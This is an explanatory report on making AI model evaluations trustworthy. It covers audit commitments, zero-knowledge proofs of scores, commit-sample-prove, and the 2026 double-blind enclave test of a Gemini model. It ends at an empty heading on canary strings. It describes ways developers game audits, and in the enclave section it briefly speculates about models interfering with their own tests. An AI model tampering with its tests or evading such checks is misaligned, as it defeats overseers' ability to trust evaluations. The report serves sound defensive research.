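The design follows a pattern from election audits. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots after an election. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) defines the guarantee as a limit, set in advance, on the chance that the audit misses a wrong reported outcome. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, by Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark, explains that officials keep examining ballots until the sample gives strong enough evidence that a full hand count would confirm the result.

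Officials draw the sample from a ballot manifest, which records how many ballots each batch contains and serves the same purpose as NoCherry's list of hashed values. They choose the seed by rolling dice in public. Colorado rolls ten-sided dice 20 times, giving 10^20 possible seeds, and feeds the result into a random number generator based on SHA-256. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), which describes this practice, warns that the order of the ballots must be fixed before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise someone could arrange the stacks so that the chosen ballots support a false result. For audits at polling places, the paper suggests that rolling dice locally after stacking the ballots may be safer than using one seed for the whole state.

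People who distrust a dice ceremony need to attend it or watch a recording. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018), by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, notes that San Francisco's ceremony for its June 2016 audit is on video. With a beacon, anyone can check the value later from its signature, and the beacon publishes a new value every few seconds.

Election auditors rely on a separate compliance audit, not the random draw, for evidence that the manifest is correct and the pile of ballots is complete. Rivest's paper explicitly assumes a correct manifest. According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), the compliance audit covers the count of ballots issued and returned, registration records, the lists of people who voted, the security of the storage rooms and the logs of who handled the ballots. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) calls a risk-limiting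 audit "mere theater" if there is no strong evidence that the paper trail is accurate.

This part of the work can be harder than the sampling. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* notes that small errors in the recorded batch sizes can invalidate the guarantee of the most efficient methods, and that compiling the manifest can be the largest cost of an audit. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* gives a method for working with an imperfect manifest. If both the manifest and the reported outcome are wrong, the method makes a full hand count more likely than it would be with a correct manifest. NoCherry similarly penalizes gaps by failing a holder who can't produce a chosen case.

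Officials who doubt an election result can count every ballot. The equivalent for a private test set is to publish all of it, which ends its use as a secret test. PeerBench routinely publishes each test when retiring it. NoCherry has no such step, so cases that the draw never picks may never be revealed.

Earlier work on automated decisions also combined commitments with public randomness. "Accountable Algorithms", a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and co-authors, considers how a government agency could show that it applied one fixed rule to everybody without publishing the rule. The agency would commit to the rule in advance and take any random inputs from a source outside its control. Karamuk and colleagues credit the article with describing the danger of repeated draws and proposing a beacon as the seed. Their own additions are the registration servers, the receipts that anyone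 can check offline and the rules about names.

### When the auditor picks the cases

The auditor could more simply choose the cases at random, without a beacon or a set of servers. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) describe such an audit in *TRUCE*, a system from Microsoft Research India for running private tests. The owner commits to each case separately, the auditor picks positions on the list at random, and the owner opens those cases.

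If all the opened cases are good, the auditor concludes that at least a share α of the whole set is good. A set below that share would pass a check of κ cases with probability at most about α^κ. For a 95% share and 100 cases, this is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. For a draw of 100 from a set of 1,000 cases with fifty bad ones, the detection formula gives a slightly lower probability of missing all fifty, 0.0045, because it assumes that the draw never picks the same case twice.

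This simpler method is enough for an auditor who needs to convince only themselves, because they know they chose the positions at random after the owner had committed. Other readers can't tell this from the record, which would look the same if the auditor and owner had agreed on the positions beforehand. NoCherry's extra parts are worth having when many people need to rely on the audit and have no reason to trust the auditor.

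Rajore and colleagues also point out that an owner can show the auditor a good set of cases and then test models on a bad one. NoCherry's receipts don't rule this out on their own, because they show that the sample came from the committed list but not that a published score did. To rule it out, the evaluator would have to publish the commitment's hash with the score and prove that the run used the committed files.

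One way to prove it is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. The environment checks that the cases match the commitment, then runs the model on them. Rajore and colleagues found that running a language model with 7 billion parameters in such an environment added about 1% to the time per case. They also tried secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides compute the result together on encrypted data. That took about 230 times as long as an ordinary run and moved roughly 199,000 gigabytes of data for 5,153 cases. Protected hardware is much faster, but its users have to trust the hardware.

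Karamuk and colleagues intend NoCherry for a video benchmark in which institutions will commit to both the test cases and the generated responses. Reviewers can then compare the two for every case in the sample, which makes it harder to use a different set for scoring. The holder could still switch sets if they could also invent the responses.

### The right cases

A clean sample shows that the committed cases are probably sound, but not that they are the right ones to test. *Benchmarking is Broken* describes two models that each solve half of all tasks of some kind. If the test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second 0%, although they are equally good. Every question in that test can be well written and have a correct answer, so an auditor could draw 100 of them by public randomness and find nothing wrong.

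This can happen without any intent to mislead. According to the same paper, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, kept only questions that five models had failed. That puts those five at a disadvantage against any later model.

Election officials can compare the number of ballots with the list of people who voted. An evaluator who writes test cases usually has no such outside record, so nobody else knows how many cases they wrote or which ones they discarded. The evaluator can publish a rule for choosing cases before writing any, or take cases from a source that others also hold, such as a licensing exam or a public archive. An auditor can then check the sampled cases against the rule, but can't detect cases that the evaluator wrongly left out unless the auditor can also search the source.

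In the ideal design described in *Benchmarking is Broken*, evaluators write their tests before a model's release, keep them secret, test all models at once and never reuse a case. These rules are meant to prevent evaluators from choosing cases in response to a model's outputs. PeerBench's prototype relaxes these rules so that new models can get a score immediately.

Keeping the file private also doesn't stop the cases from reaching developers. When an evaluator sends questions to a commercial model, the company that runs it can store them. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have passed test data to the makers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. A developer can then train its next model on the stored cases, and a random draw from the list would not reveal that it had done so.

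### Use so far

Nobody has yet reported how NoCherry performs in real use. Karamuk and colleagues say the current version has not been used in production, and they leave measurements from the planned video benchmark to future work. Institutions will join that benchmark by invitation and run one server each, which ties each key to a known organisation and limits retries under new identities. The benchmark will also require the chosen cases to be revealed. Until it runs, it is unclear how often honest institutions will fail an audit because of a slow connection, and whether auditors will query the servers afterwards.

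The protocol is too new for its lack of users to be evidence against it, but a simpler tool, PRML, has also struggled to find users. PRML is a format for recording an evaluation's pass mark, dataset and other settings in a file, which is then hashed and timestamped before the run. On Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, its developer describes adoption of this kind of check as close to zero. By the end of August 2026, the project had received no outside money and completed no paid pilot, and one assurance firm had objected that its own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. The developer intends to put PRML into maintenance mode if, by 1 February 2027, no organisation has required it, paid for work with it or built it into an evaluation framework.

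## Fixing the model before it meets the test data

NoCherry stops an evaluator from swapping cases, but it doesn't stop a developer who learns the cases from changing the model to pass them. Developers often learn the cases because many audits use public benchmarks, and a company that audits another company's model usually gives the developer the test data without ensuring that the model is already final. To prevent this, the developer also has to commit to the model before seeing the cases.

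### Proving a score without showing the model

Developers usually want to keep their models secret, which makes their reported scores hard to verify. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the statement might be that a hidden model correctly answers at least 95% of the cases in a certain file. The developer publishes a commitment to the model, runs the model on the cases and computes a proof. The evaluator checks the proof against the commitment and the file, without seeing the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the model scores below 95%, the developer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

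*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for proving which model produced a set of test results, built for standard neural networks. The developer publishes a hash of the model's parameters and computes one proof per test case, showing that a model with that hash gave the reported answer. The developer can release all the proofs, or combine them into one that reveals only the overall score. Computing a proof takes far more computation than running the model. A language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token needs a separate proof. South and colleagues demonstrated the system only with small language models.

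The commitment remains useful after the audit. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that uses a certified model to decide claims. The company could pass the audit with one model and then use another, so a customer may want proof that the certified model made the decision. Since proofs are slow, South and colleagues suggest that a company can answer at once and prove its answers later, or prove only those that someone challenges. Suppose 5% of the company's answers differ from those the certified model would have given. If customers challenge 100 answers at random, the chance that none of them differs is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

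### A correct proof about known cases

A zero-knowledge proof applies to one file of cases. A model that memorised the answers in that file and guessed at everything else would get a perfect score on it, and its developer could truthfully prove that score. Someone who wants to know how the model will handle next month's cases would learn almost nothing from the proof.

An insurer that saves money by refusing claims has a motive to exploit this. The model that Luck and colleagues fitted to a known audit set scored above 99% on that set and under 30% on fresh cases. In some of their tests, knowing part of the audit set was enough. The cryptography worked as designed throughout. A proof that the developer followed an agreed training procedure would not have prevented this, because the developer still chooses the training data.

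Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly exposed to this kind of dishonest developer. Three have no protection, and in one of those the developer supplies the audit data. The other three are methods for proving accuracy. Their descriptions don't specify when the developer sees the audit cases, but they suggest using public datasets, which a developer would know beforehand. Luck and colleagues stress that the schemes are not technically wrong, since each proves what its designers said it proves, but an audit needs more than that.

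Of the three schemes that held up, two check the model on real queries during use. In the third, which Daniel Kang and co-authors published in 2022, the developer commits to the model, the client commits to the test set, and both put money into escrow before the client reveals the cases. A developer who then can't or won't prove the promised accuracy loses the deposit. This order prevents the developer from fitting the model to the cases and the client from switching to harder ones later. However, Kang and co-authors gave no formal guarantee for cases outside the test set.

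### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues supply such a guarantee. They begin by defining what a secure audit must achieve, and they define it for the distribution, meaning the source from which the evaluator draws cases, rather than for one file. The definition has four parts:

- A developer whose model meets the standard on the distribution passes, except with a small probability.
- The developer can't change the model after committing to it.
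- The evaluator learns nothing about the model except that it meets the standard.
- A developer whose model clearly misses the standard on the distribution fails with high probability, however they made the model.

The last part, which is new, includes the word "clearly" because no sample can distinguish an error rate of 5.0% from one of 5.1% with certainty. The definition therefore has a margin, and only models that miss the standard by more than that margin have to fail.

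The protocol that meets this definition has three steps, in a fixed order:

1. The developer commits to the model and sends the commitment to the evaluator.
2. The evaluator draws n fresh cases independently from the distribution and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches the required score on those cases.

Luck and colleagues call this commit-sample-prove. Existing proof systems can serve as the third step. One of the six exposed schemes, a 2020 method for decision trees, becomes secure when an evaluator uses it for that step.

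Whatever the test sample is, a developer who sees it before fixing the model can build one that does well on that sample and badly elsewhere, for example by having it memorise the answers. If the developer fixes the model first, a bad model will do well only if the evaluator happens to draw a sample that suits it, and only a tiny share of random samples of a few thousand cases will.

### How many fresh cases the guarantee needs

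Let t be the highest acceptable error rate and δ a margin that the evaluator chooses. The model passes if its error rate on the n fresh cases is at most t + δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, says that the measured error rate differs from the true one by δ or more with probability at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

This probability therefore limits both the chance that a model with a true error rate of t or less fails and the chance that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes. Luck and colleagues' main theorem shows that these limits carry over to the whole protocol once the small chance that a developer defeats the proof system or the commitment is added.

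With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives about 0.0007, so either mistake happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 audits. A margin of 1 point needs 40,000 cases for the same confidence. The table applies the formula to a standard that allows at most 5% errors, with the chance of each kind of mistake limited to 0.1%.

| Margin δ | Fresh cases needed | Highest measured error rate that passes | True error rates that almost never pass |
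|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,500 | 10% | above 15% |
| 2 points | about 9,500 | 7% | above 9% |
| 1 point | about 38,000 | 6% | above 7% |
| 0.5 points | about 152,000 | 5.5% | above 6% |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. Luck and colleagues consider 10,000 or 40,000 cases reasonable, since typical datasets hold tens or hundreds of thousands of records. Datasets of insurance claims or loan applications, which they have in mind, are that large, but tests made up of long tasks that each take an expert days to write are not. With 200 cases, the margin grows to about 14 points, and a pass rules out only error rates above roughly 33%.

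Gross fraud is much easier to catch. A model that gets under 30% of fresh cases right has less than a 6 in a million chance (0.3^10) of getting ten in a row right. The evaluator needs thousands of cases only to distinguish a model that meets the standard from one that narrowly misses it.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator follows the protocol. If the evaluator shows the cases to the developer before the commitment, the guarantee no longer holds, and an outsider couldn't tell from the audit record. The method also can't certify properties that a test set doesn't measure, such as whether the training method protects the people in the training data.

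### Why a test set works only once

In the second step, the developer receives the cases and so already knows them when building the next model. The formula doesn't apply to that model, because it holds only for a model that the developer chose independently of the sample. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public dataset or reuses a test set when the developer has already learned a substantial part of it.

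An evaluator can audit many models with the same set of cases if every developer commits to a model before anyone reveals the cases. With 20 models, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is at most 20 times the chance for a single model. To keep the overall chance at 0.1% with a margin of 2 points, the evaluator needs about 13,200 cases instead of the 9,500 needed for one model, which is still far fewer than 20 separate sets would require.

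For later models, the evaluator must collect new data, hide the cases even during the audit, or continuously check the model on what users send. The evaluator can hide the cases with the slow multi-party computation or the protected hardware that Rajore and colleagues tested. Luck and colleagues leave comparing these options to later work.

Fresh cases also don't stop a developer from trying repeatedly. The theorem covers a single audit, and a developer who fails can commit to another model and ask for another set of cases. If each audit has a 0.1% chance of passing a bad model, a developer who submits 100 bad models has almost a 10% chance of getting one certified. Readers of a certificate therefore need to know how many audits the developer failed before it, which they can find out only if the evaluator publishes the failures too.

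### Test sets from a public random value

Collecting thousands of fresh cases for each audit takes a lot of work, and so does scoring them if people have to judge every answer. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) show in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* how an evaluator can leave most of this work to the developer without having to trust them.

In one setting, the cases come from a generator, a program that turns random bits into test cases. The parties first fix the model, the generator, the scoring rules and the method for deriving the random bits from a public value. That value, such as a lottery result or the output of a randomness beacon, appears later and determines the whole test set. Anyone can rebuild the set from it, and neither the developer nor the evaluator can choose which cases the set contains. Couteau and colleagues argue that a lottery is a natural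 source because anyone able to rig one could normally profit from it more directly.

Suppose the developer claims that the model gives harmful answers in 3% of cases. The evaluator wants to accept the claim if the true rate is within 1 percentage point of it, and to reject it if the true rate is more than 3 points away. If the true rate is between 1 and 3 points away, either verdict is acceptable. The difference between these two limits is the tolerance gap g, here 2 points or 0.02. A smaller g makes the audit stricter.

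The number of cases an honest developer has to score grows in proportion to 1/g², while the number the evaluator has to score grows only in proportion to 1/g. Halving g therefore quadruples the developer's work but only doubles the evaluator's.

The saving is easiest to see in the simplest version of the method. The developer runs the model on the whole test set, scores each answer and sends the evaluator the scores. The evaluator checks that their average fits the claim, then rescores a random sample of cases. If the claim is false and the test set is representative, more than g/4 of the scores (0.5% in the example) must be wrong for the average to fit. About 600 random checks then have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong score.

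The developer has much more to do. By Couteau and colleagues' formula, the test set needs about 74,000 cases to be representative in this sense with 95% probability. They also describe a version in which the developer sends less data by giving totals for parts of the test set instead of every score. They prove that no protocol of this kind can work with fewer evaluations on either side, except by a constant factor.

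The developer must send the scores before learning which cases the evaluator will spot-check, so the evaluator can't derive the choice of cases from the same public value as the test set. Otherwise the developer could score those 600 cases honestly and invent the rest.

Once the developer has scored the set, any number of evaluators can run their own spot checks on it. The same set can also test several criteria if the parties fixed them beforehand. Using ten criteria instead of one raises the size of the set from about 74,000 cases to about 120,000. Reuse is safe because every evaluator tests the same model, which the developer fixed before the set existed. The developer's next model needs a new public value and a new set.

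When the checks rely on human judgment, a developer and an evaluator may honestly score the same answer differently. Couteau and colleagues show that the method still works if the gap g is more than twice the average disagreement between them. If the two disagree on 1% of the cases in the example, a gap of 2 points is too small, and the evaluator has to accept a less strict audit. The method assumes a known limit on disagreement, which someone has to establish separately.

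### A model that only promises to stand still

The method depends on the developer freezing the model before the public value appears. Couteau and colleagues assume this happens and offer no way to enforce it. Their framework does not cover a developer who can still change the model after learning the test set, and they consider connecting their work to research on this problem one of the most important next steps.

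Commit-sample-prove suggests one way to do it. The developer would publish a commitment to the model before the lottery draw, then prove in zero knowledge that the committed model gave the answer in each spot check. An evaluator in the example would need about 600 of these slow proofs rather than 74,000. Couteau and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs as one line of research on the problem but don't work out the details of combining them with spot checks, so how much computation it would really take is unknown.

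### Which cases a generator stands for

Nobody has to collect generated cases, and nobody can influence which ones are drawn. The evaluator saves less work with real cases, such as recorded conversations with customers. Couteau and colleagues prove that the evaluator needs on the order of 1/g² fresh real cases, however much the developer helps, unless the true rate is close to 0 or 100%. The evaluator still has to score only O(1/g) of them, but must collect them all and send them to the developer. Other evaluators can rely on the same collection only if they trust whoever gathered it.

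The certificate covers only the distribution of cases that the generator produces. If no event's probability differs by more than 2 percentage points between the generated and real cases, the overall rate of harmful answers also differs by at most 2 points. The method doesn't measure how much the two distributions differ, and measuring it may take a large collection of real cases, which the generator was meant to make unnecessary.

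Results for small groups can be much further off. If a group makes up 10% of all cases and the whole 2-point difference falls within it, the group's failure rate could be wrong by 20 points while the overall rate is wrong by only 2. Couteau and colleagues warn that generated data may represent minorities and unusual cases especially poorly.

A developer can also practise on a public generator without limit, so the exact test cases will be new to the model but of a familiar kind. If real customers' requests are messier than the generator's, a developer could train the model to handle the generator's requests almost perfectly and leave it poor at the messy ones. The certificate would be correct, but customers would learn little from it about the service they get. The public draw stops anyone from picking the cases, but whoever chooses the generator still has much of the influence that picking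 them would have given, so the developer should not choose it.

For some tests this hardly matters. When testing whether a model can solve equations of a certain form, a program that generates such equations at random comes close to sampling from the full population. For a claim about how an assistant treats its users, fresh real cases are worth collecting, even though the evaluator will have fewer of them and a wider margin of error.

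With either kind of case, a certificate applies only to the model the developer committed to. Any update requires a new commitment and a new draw, so a developer who updates a commercial model every few weeks would have to repeat the audit just as often.

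## The double-blind test of a Gemini model in 2026

When evaluators test a commercial model through the developer's servers, the developer can see their prompts. Commit-sample-prove also exposes the prompts to the developer. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without showing Google their prompts or receiving the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first test of its kind on a proprietary, frontier-class model.

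The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new auditing body led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, ran one test using prompts from MLCommons, the organisation behind the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran another with its own prompts. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It is the participants' own description, since half of the thirty authors list Google as an affiliation and the others work for the partners.

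### What a contract can secure

Evaluators have long relied on contracts and on "zero-logging" arrangements, in which the developer agrees not to store the prompts. Trask and colleagues argue that even an honest developer can accidentally include prompts in later training data. They cite a 2024 analysis by Ruijie Xu and co-authors as strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest, notes that the analysis's abstract mentions only "substantial instances" and doesn't give that fraction.

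A dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, showed how much readers may have to take on trust. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. The next month Epoch AI, the research organisation that created it, acknowledged that OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and Epoch was holding out some problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

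An evaluator can roughly check such a promise with held-out problems, because a model trained on the shared problems should do worse on the others. Suppose a model solves about half of 250 shared problems, and the evaluator holds back 50 equally hard ones. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points between the two scores, so a small amount of cheating would go unnoticed. The check also fails if the developer obtains the held-out problems. The promise is unnecessary if the evaluator never shows the developer any prompts.

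### A sealed computer that signs a statement

Confidential computing lets someone use a rented computer without fully trusting its owner. A cloud company can normally read whatever its machines process, and it could also run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, makes both much harder. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

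The enclave also produces an attestation, a signed statement containing hashes of the software it has loaded. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, a forger could sign an attestation for software that never ran.

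The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, and each layer hashes the next before handing over control. Changing any layer changes the statement. Before sending data, the user checks the statement's signature and compares its hashes with the expected ones. The user also sends the enclave a random number that the statement must include, so nobody can present an old statement as a new one. The statement also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. Tying the encrypted connection to that key ensures that the data reaches only the enclave the user checked.

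A hash is of little use to someone who doesn't know which software it belongs to. In the full design, anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. A single person who gets a different result can expose a substitution. The chip's lowest-level code is closed, so users have to trust the chip maker for that part.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe to use. An enclave could truthfully attest to a program that sends every prompt to Google. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that permits remote logins, which could let an administrator change the code after the enclave had signed its attestation. The designers therefore have to remove remote access and block any way for the application to send data out.

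### Two parties with secrets

So far this protects one user from the cloud company, but a double-blind test has to protect two users from each other. Trask and colleagues describe two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that compares the balances, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the enclave's attestation before sending in a balance.

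An AI test is harder because the two sides may also want to hide code. Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may not want to reveal its grading method. But an evaluator who can't read Google's code can't tell whether it copies the prompts out of the enclave.

The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions do basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and cannot access a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and the other side reads everything else. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve it.

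Google did not fully meet this condition in the pilot. Gemini's software uses proprietary functions, and the participants judged that replacing them all with open ones would take too much engineering work. As a result, some of the code could not be inspected and was not limited to the approved list. Google told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI accepted it.

### Where the prompts, weights and scores went

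The tested model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had made generally available in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family. Google sent the model's weights over an encrypted connection into an enclave in its own cloud. The enclave used an Intel processor with memory encryption and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip.

AVERI encrypted the prompts before they entered the enclave and decrypted the model's answers afterwards. Its staff then graded the answers. MINT Research, drawing on AVERI's pilot report, says AVERI also gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

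| Item | Could Google see it? | Could AVERI see it? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| The model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| Scores and findings | Only what AVERI put in its confidential report | Yes | No |

Google could not see the prompts or answers in Singapore's test either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The test was meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues don't report who graded it or what Google learned from it.

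AVERI's prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model has ever processed. The technical report doesn't give the number of prompts. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 private prompts per language for version 1.0, but the pilot used only a selection from the benchmark.

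It is also unclear how much computing time, labor and money the test took. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing time at under 5%, but they cite NVIDIA's 2023 measurements and report none from the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle but don't say how many hours or how much money either took. According to MINT Research, AVERI accepted no payment for the work. AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies, but it accepts free use of models from several, including Google DeepMind. OpenMined thanks Google for early funding of PySyft.

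The published outcome is therefore evidence that the method works on a real model and real secrets. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, had only run GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Moving the files and running the computation took 71 seconds.

### Testing the pilot against the five guarantees

The pilot protects unseen cases well. If Google stored nothing, AVERI can reuse the same prompts on the next Gemini. After even one ordinary test through Google's servers, AVERI would have to assume that Google might have the prompts.

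MLCommons has private prompts but also publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language, so a developer can still practise on similar cases, as with a public generator.

Trask and colleagues don't describe any step that fixed the prompts in a way outsiders could check, so readers can't confirm that the list stayed the same. AVERI had to upload its prompts before the model could answer them, so within a single run the list came before the outputs. But the attestation covers the software, which was the same whatever prompts AVERI loaded. AVERI could have run one list, disliked the result and loaded another, and no published record would show it. The technical report refers to version 1.0 of the benchmark in one place and version 1.4 of its hazard criteria in another, so readers can't be sure which version the prompts belong to.

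The enclave could easily close this gap by checking the prompts against a commitment published beforehand, as in the TRUCE system. Trask and colleagues also don't explain how the selection from the reserve set was made, so the pilot gives no evidence that the draw was fair.

Full reporting is missing too. PySyft lets the two sides decide whether one or both of them receive the result, and the technical report mentions no duty to publish it. The enclave does prevent one kind of selection. Its host can switch it off at any time, but a developer who can't read the answers can't stop a run because they look bad. Once the developer has the evaluator's report, though, it can choose whether to mention the test. It could also test many variants this way and announce only the best, as on Chatbot Arena.

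It is also unclear how closely the tested model matched the one customers use. Google supplied the weights, and Trask and colleagues describe no comparison with the weights behind the public service. A hash of the tested weights, signed by the enclave, would have served as a model commitment. To match the tested model, the public service would also have to use the same instructions and filters, which affect the model's answers.

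Some existing work goes further. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose combining the two uses of enclaves so that users can verify that the model they are talking to complied with the audit.

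Even with the right model, the test prompts may not represent what real users write. MLCommons warns that experts wrote the benchmark's prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, and that "they are not real prompts". A model that refuses every clear-cut request might still help someone who disguises a request for help with a crime or spreads it over several messages. Singapore's prompts partly address this problem by covering a local context that a general benchmark could miss, but outsiders can't judge how well they cover it.

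None of the five guarantees covers grading, which also differed from AILuminate's usual practice. The official benchmark uses a set of AI models to judge answers, whereas AVERI's staff graded the answers in the pilot. Human graders may handle ambiguous answers better, but their score would not be directly comparable with AILuminate's published grades.

### Why both sides want secrecy

Evaluators who had a model's weights could keep their prompts private by running the model on their own computers. Developers rarely allow this, because weights are expensive to produce and dangerous if stolen. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights for the purpose of protecting a benchmark. An enclave offers a way to test such models even if developers continue to withhold unencrypted weights.

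Secrecy matters more when the prompts are sensitive. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be most useful for cybersecurity and for government bodies. A security agency might want to know whether a model can exploit a weakness that only the agency has found. It could not test this on a company's ordinary servers without revealing the weakness.

An enclave also benefits an honest developer, because without one, sceptics can attribute any high score to leaked prompts and the developer has no good way to prove them wrong. This benefit depends on publishing the score, which nobody did in this pilot.

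Demand for such tests may grow as laws start to require outside audits. According to MINT Research, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to commission annual independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. An enclave would let an auditor examine a model that the developer refuses to hand over.

### Google as developer, host and verifier

Enclaves protect users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. That is a reasonable assumption when the cloud company has no interest in the data. In the pilot, the cloud company also owned the model being tested, so it had the most to gain from seeing the prompts.

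Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated how it builds the system. But nobody else can reproduce the individual builds, because they depend on private signing keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this means an evaluator has to trust Google more.

Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report supports a weaker claim. If the enclave worked as described, an ordinary server log could not have captured the prompts, which rules out the most likely kind of accidental leak. Deliberate cheating would have been harder than in an ordinary test, but AVERI couldn't fully rule it out because some of Google's code was closed and Google itself verified the attestation.

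Hosting the enclave with a company that has no stake in the test would remove part of the conflict. The 2024 trial did this by running on Microsoft's cloud, but Google might hesitate to place valuable weights with a competitor. Someone other than Google could also verify the attestation. Even with both changes, the two sides would still have to trust the chip makers.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help with models capable of interfering with their own tests. They suggest that if a model altered its weights or the test software, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the attestation they describe hashes software as it loads, so by itself it could miss a later change. Their example of an administrator changing the code after the signature shows how this could happen. To catch such a change, the enclave would have to keep checking while the model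 runs.

The pilot also used a model small enough to fit on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many machines working together. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as the next step but have not yet demonstrated one for this kind of test.

### Prompts that nobody else can judge

Hiding the prompts from Google also makes the evaluator's mistakes harder to find. Suppose AVERI reported that the model gave harmful answers to 10 of 100 prompts. Google might suspect that four of the ten were harmless chemistry questions, but it would have neither the prompts nor the answers to check, and could rerun the model only on its own prompts. The public would know even less, so people would have to rely on AVERI's reputation for both the choice of prompts and the grading.

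MLCommons' working groups, which included AVERI representatives, wrote the hazard definitions and the criteria for a violation. Outside suppliers wrote the prompts under confidentiality agreements, and the prompts were not widely shared with the working groups. These procedures offer some reassurance because they separate the people who set the rules from those who wrote the prompts, but readers still have to trust that the prompts are good.

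An evaluator could use a protocol such as NoCherry to draw a random sample of its prompts for independent reviewers to inspect. Publishing even a few prompts about biological weapons might be dangerous, so the evaluator could show them only to reviewers with suitable clearance. Those reviewers would also need the model's answers to check the grading. Google would then have a second opinion on whether its model had failed the prompts, still without seeing them.

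## The BIG-bench canary string

An enclave protects prompts that are still secret, but most benchmarks are public files that any developer's web crawler can collect. Their creators can only mark the files and ask developers not to train on them. The best-known mark is the canary string from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks published in 2022. Each task file is supposed to contain the same string, which includes an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits.

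There are about 3 × 10^38 possible identifiers of that length, so a model has almost no chance of guessing the right one. Developers can filter their training data for the string, and outsiders can ask a trained model to write it out. If the model gets every digit right without a web search, the string was almost certainly in its training data.

jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a short blog note, compares the string to the EICAR file, a harmless text that antivirus programs treat as a virus so that users can check that the programs work. That arrangement depends on the makers of antivirus software taking part. Canary strings depend on developers in the same way. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, point out, they work only if the people who train models know about them and act on them.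 They are no defence against a developer who wants the cases in the training data.

Many later benchmarks use a longer string that contains the BIG-bench one, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post. A developer who filters for the original string therefore also removes benchmarks they have never heard of. But when a model reproduces the string, nobody can tell which benchmark's files it came from.

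### Models that reproduce it

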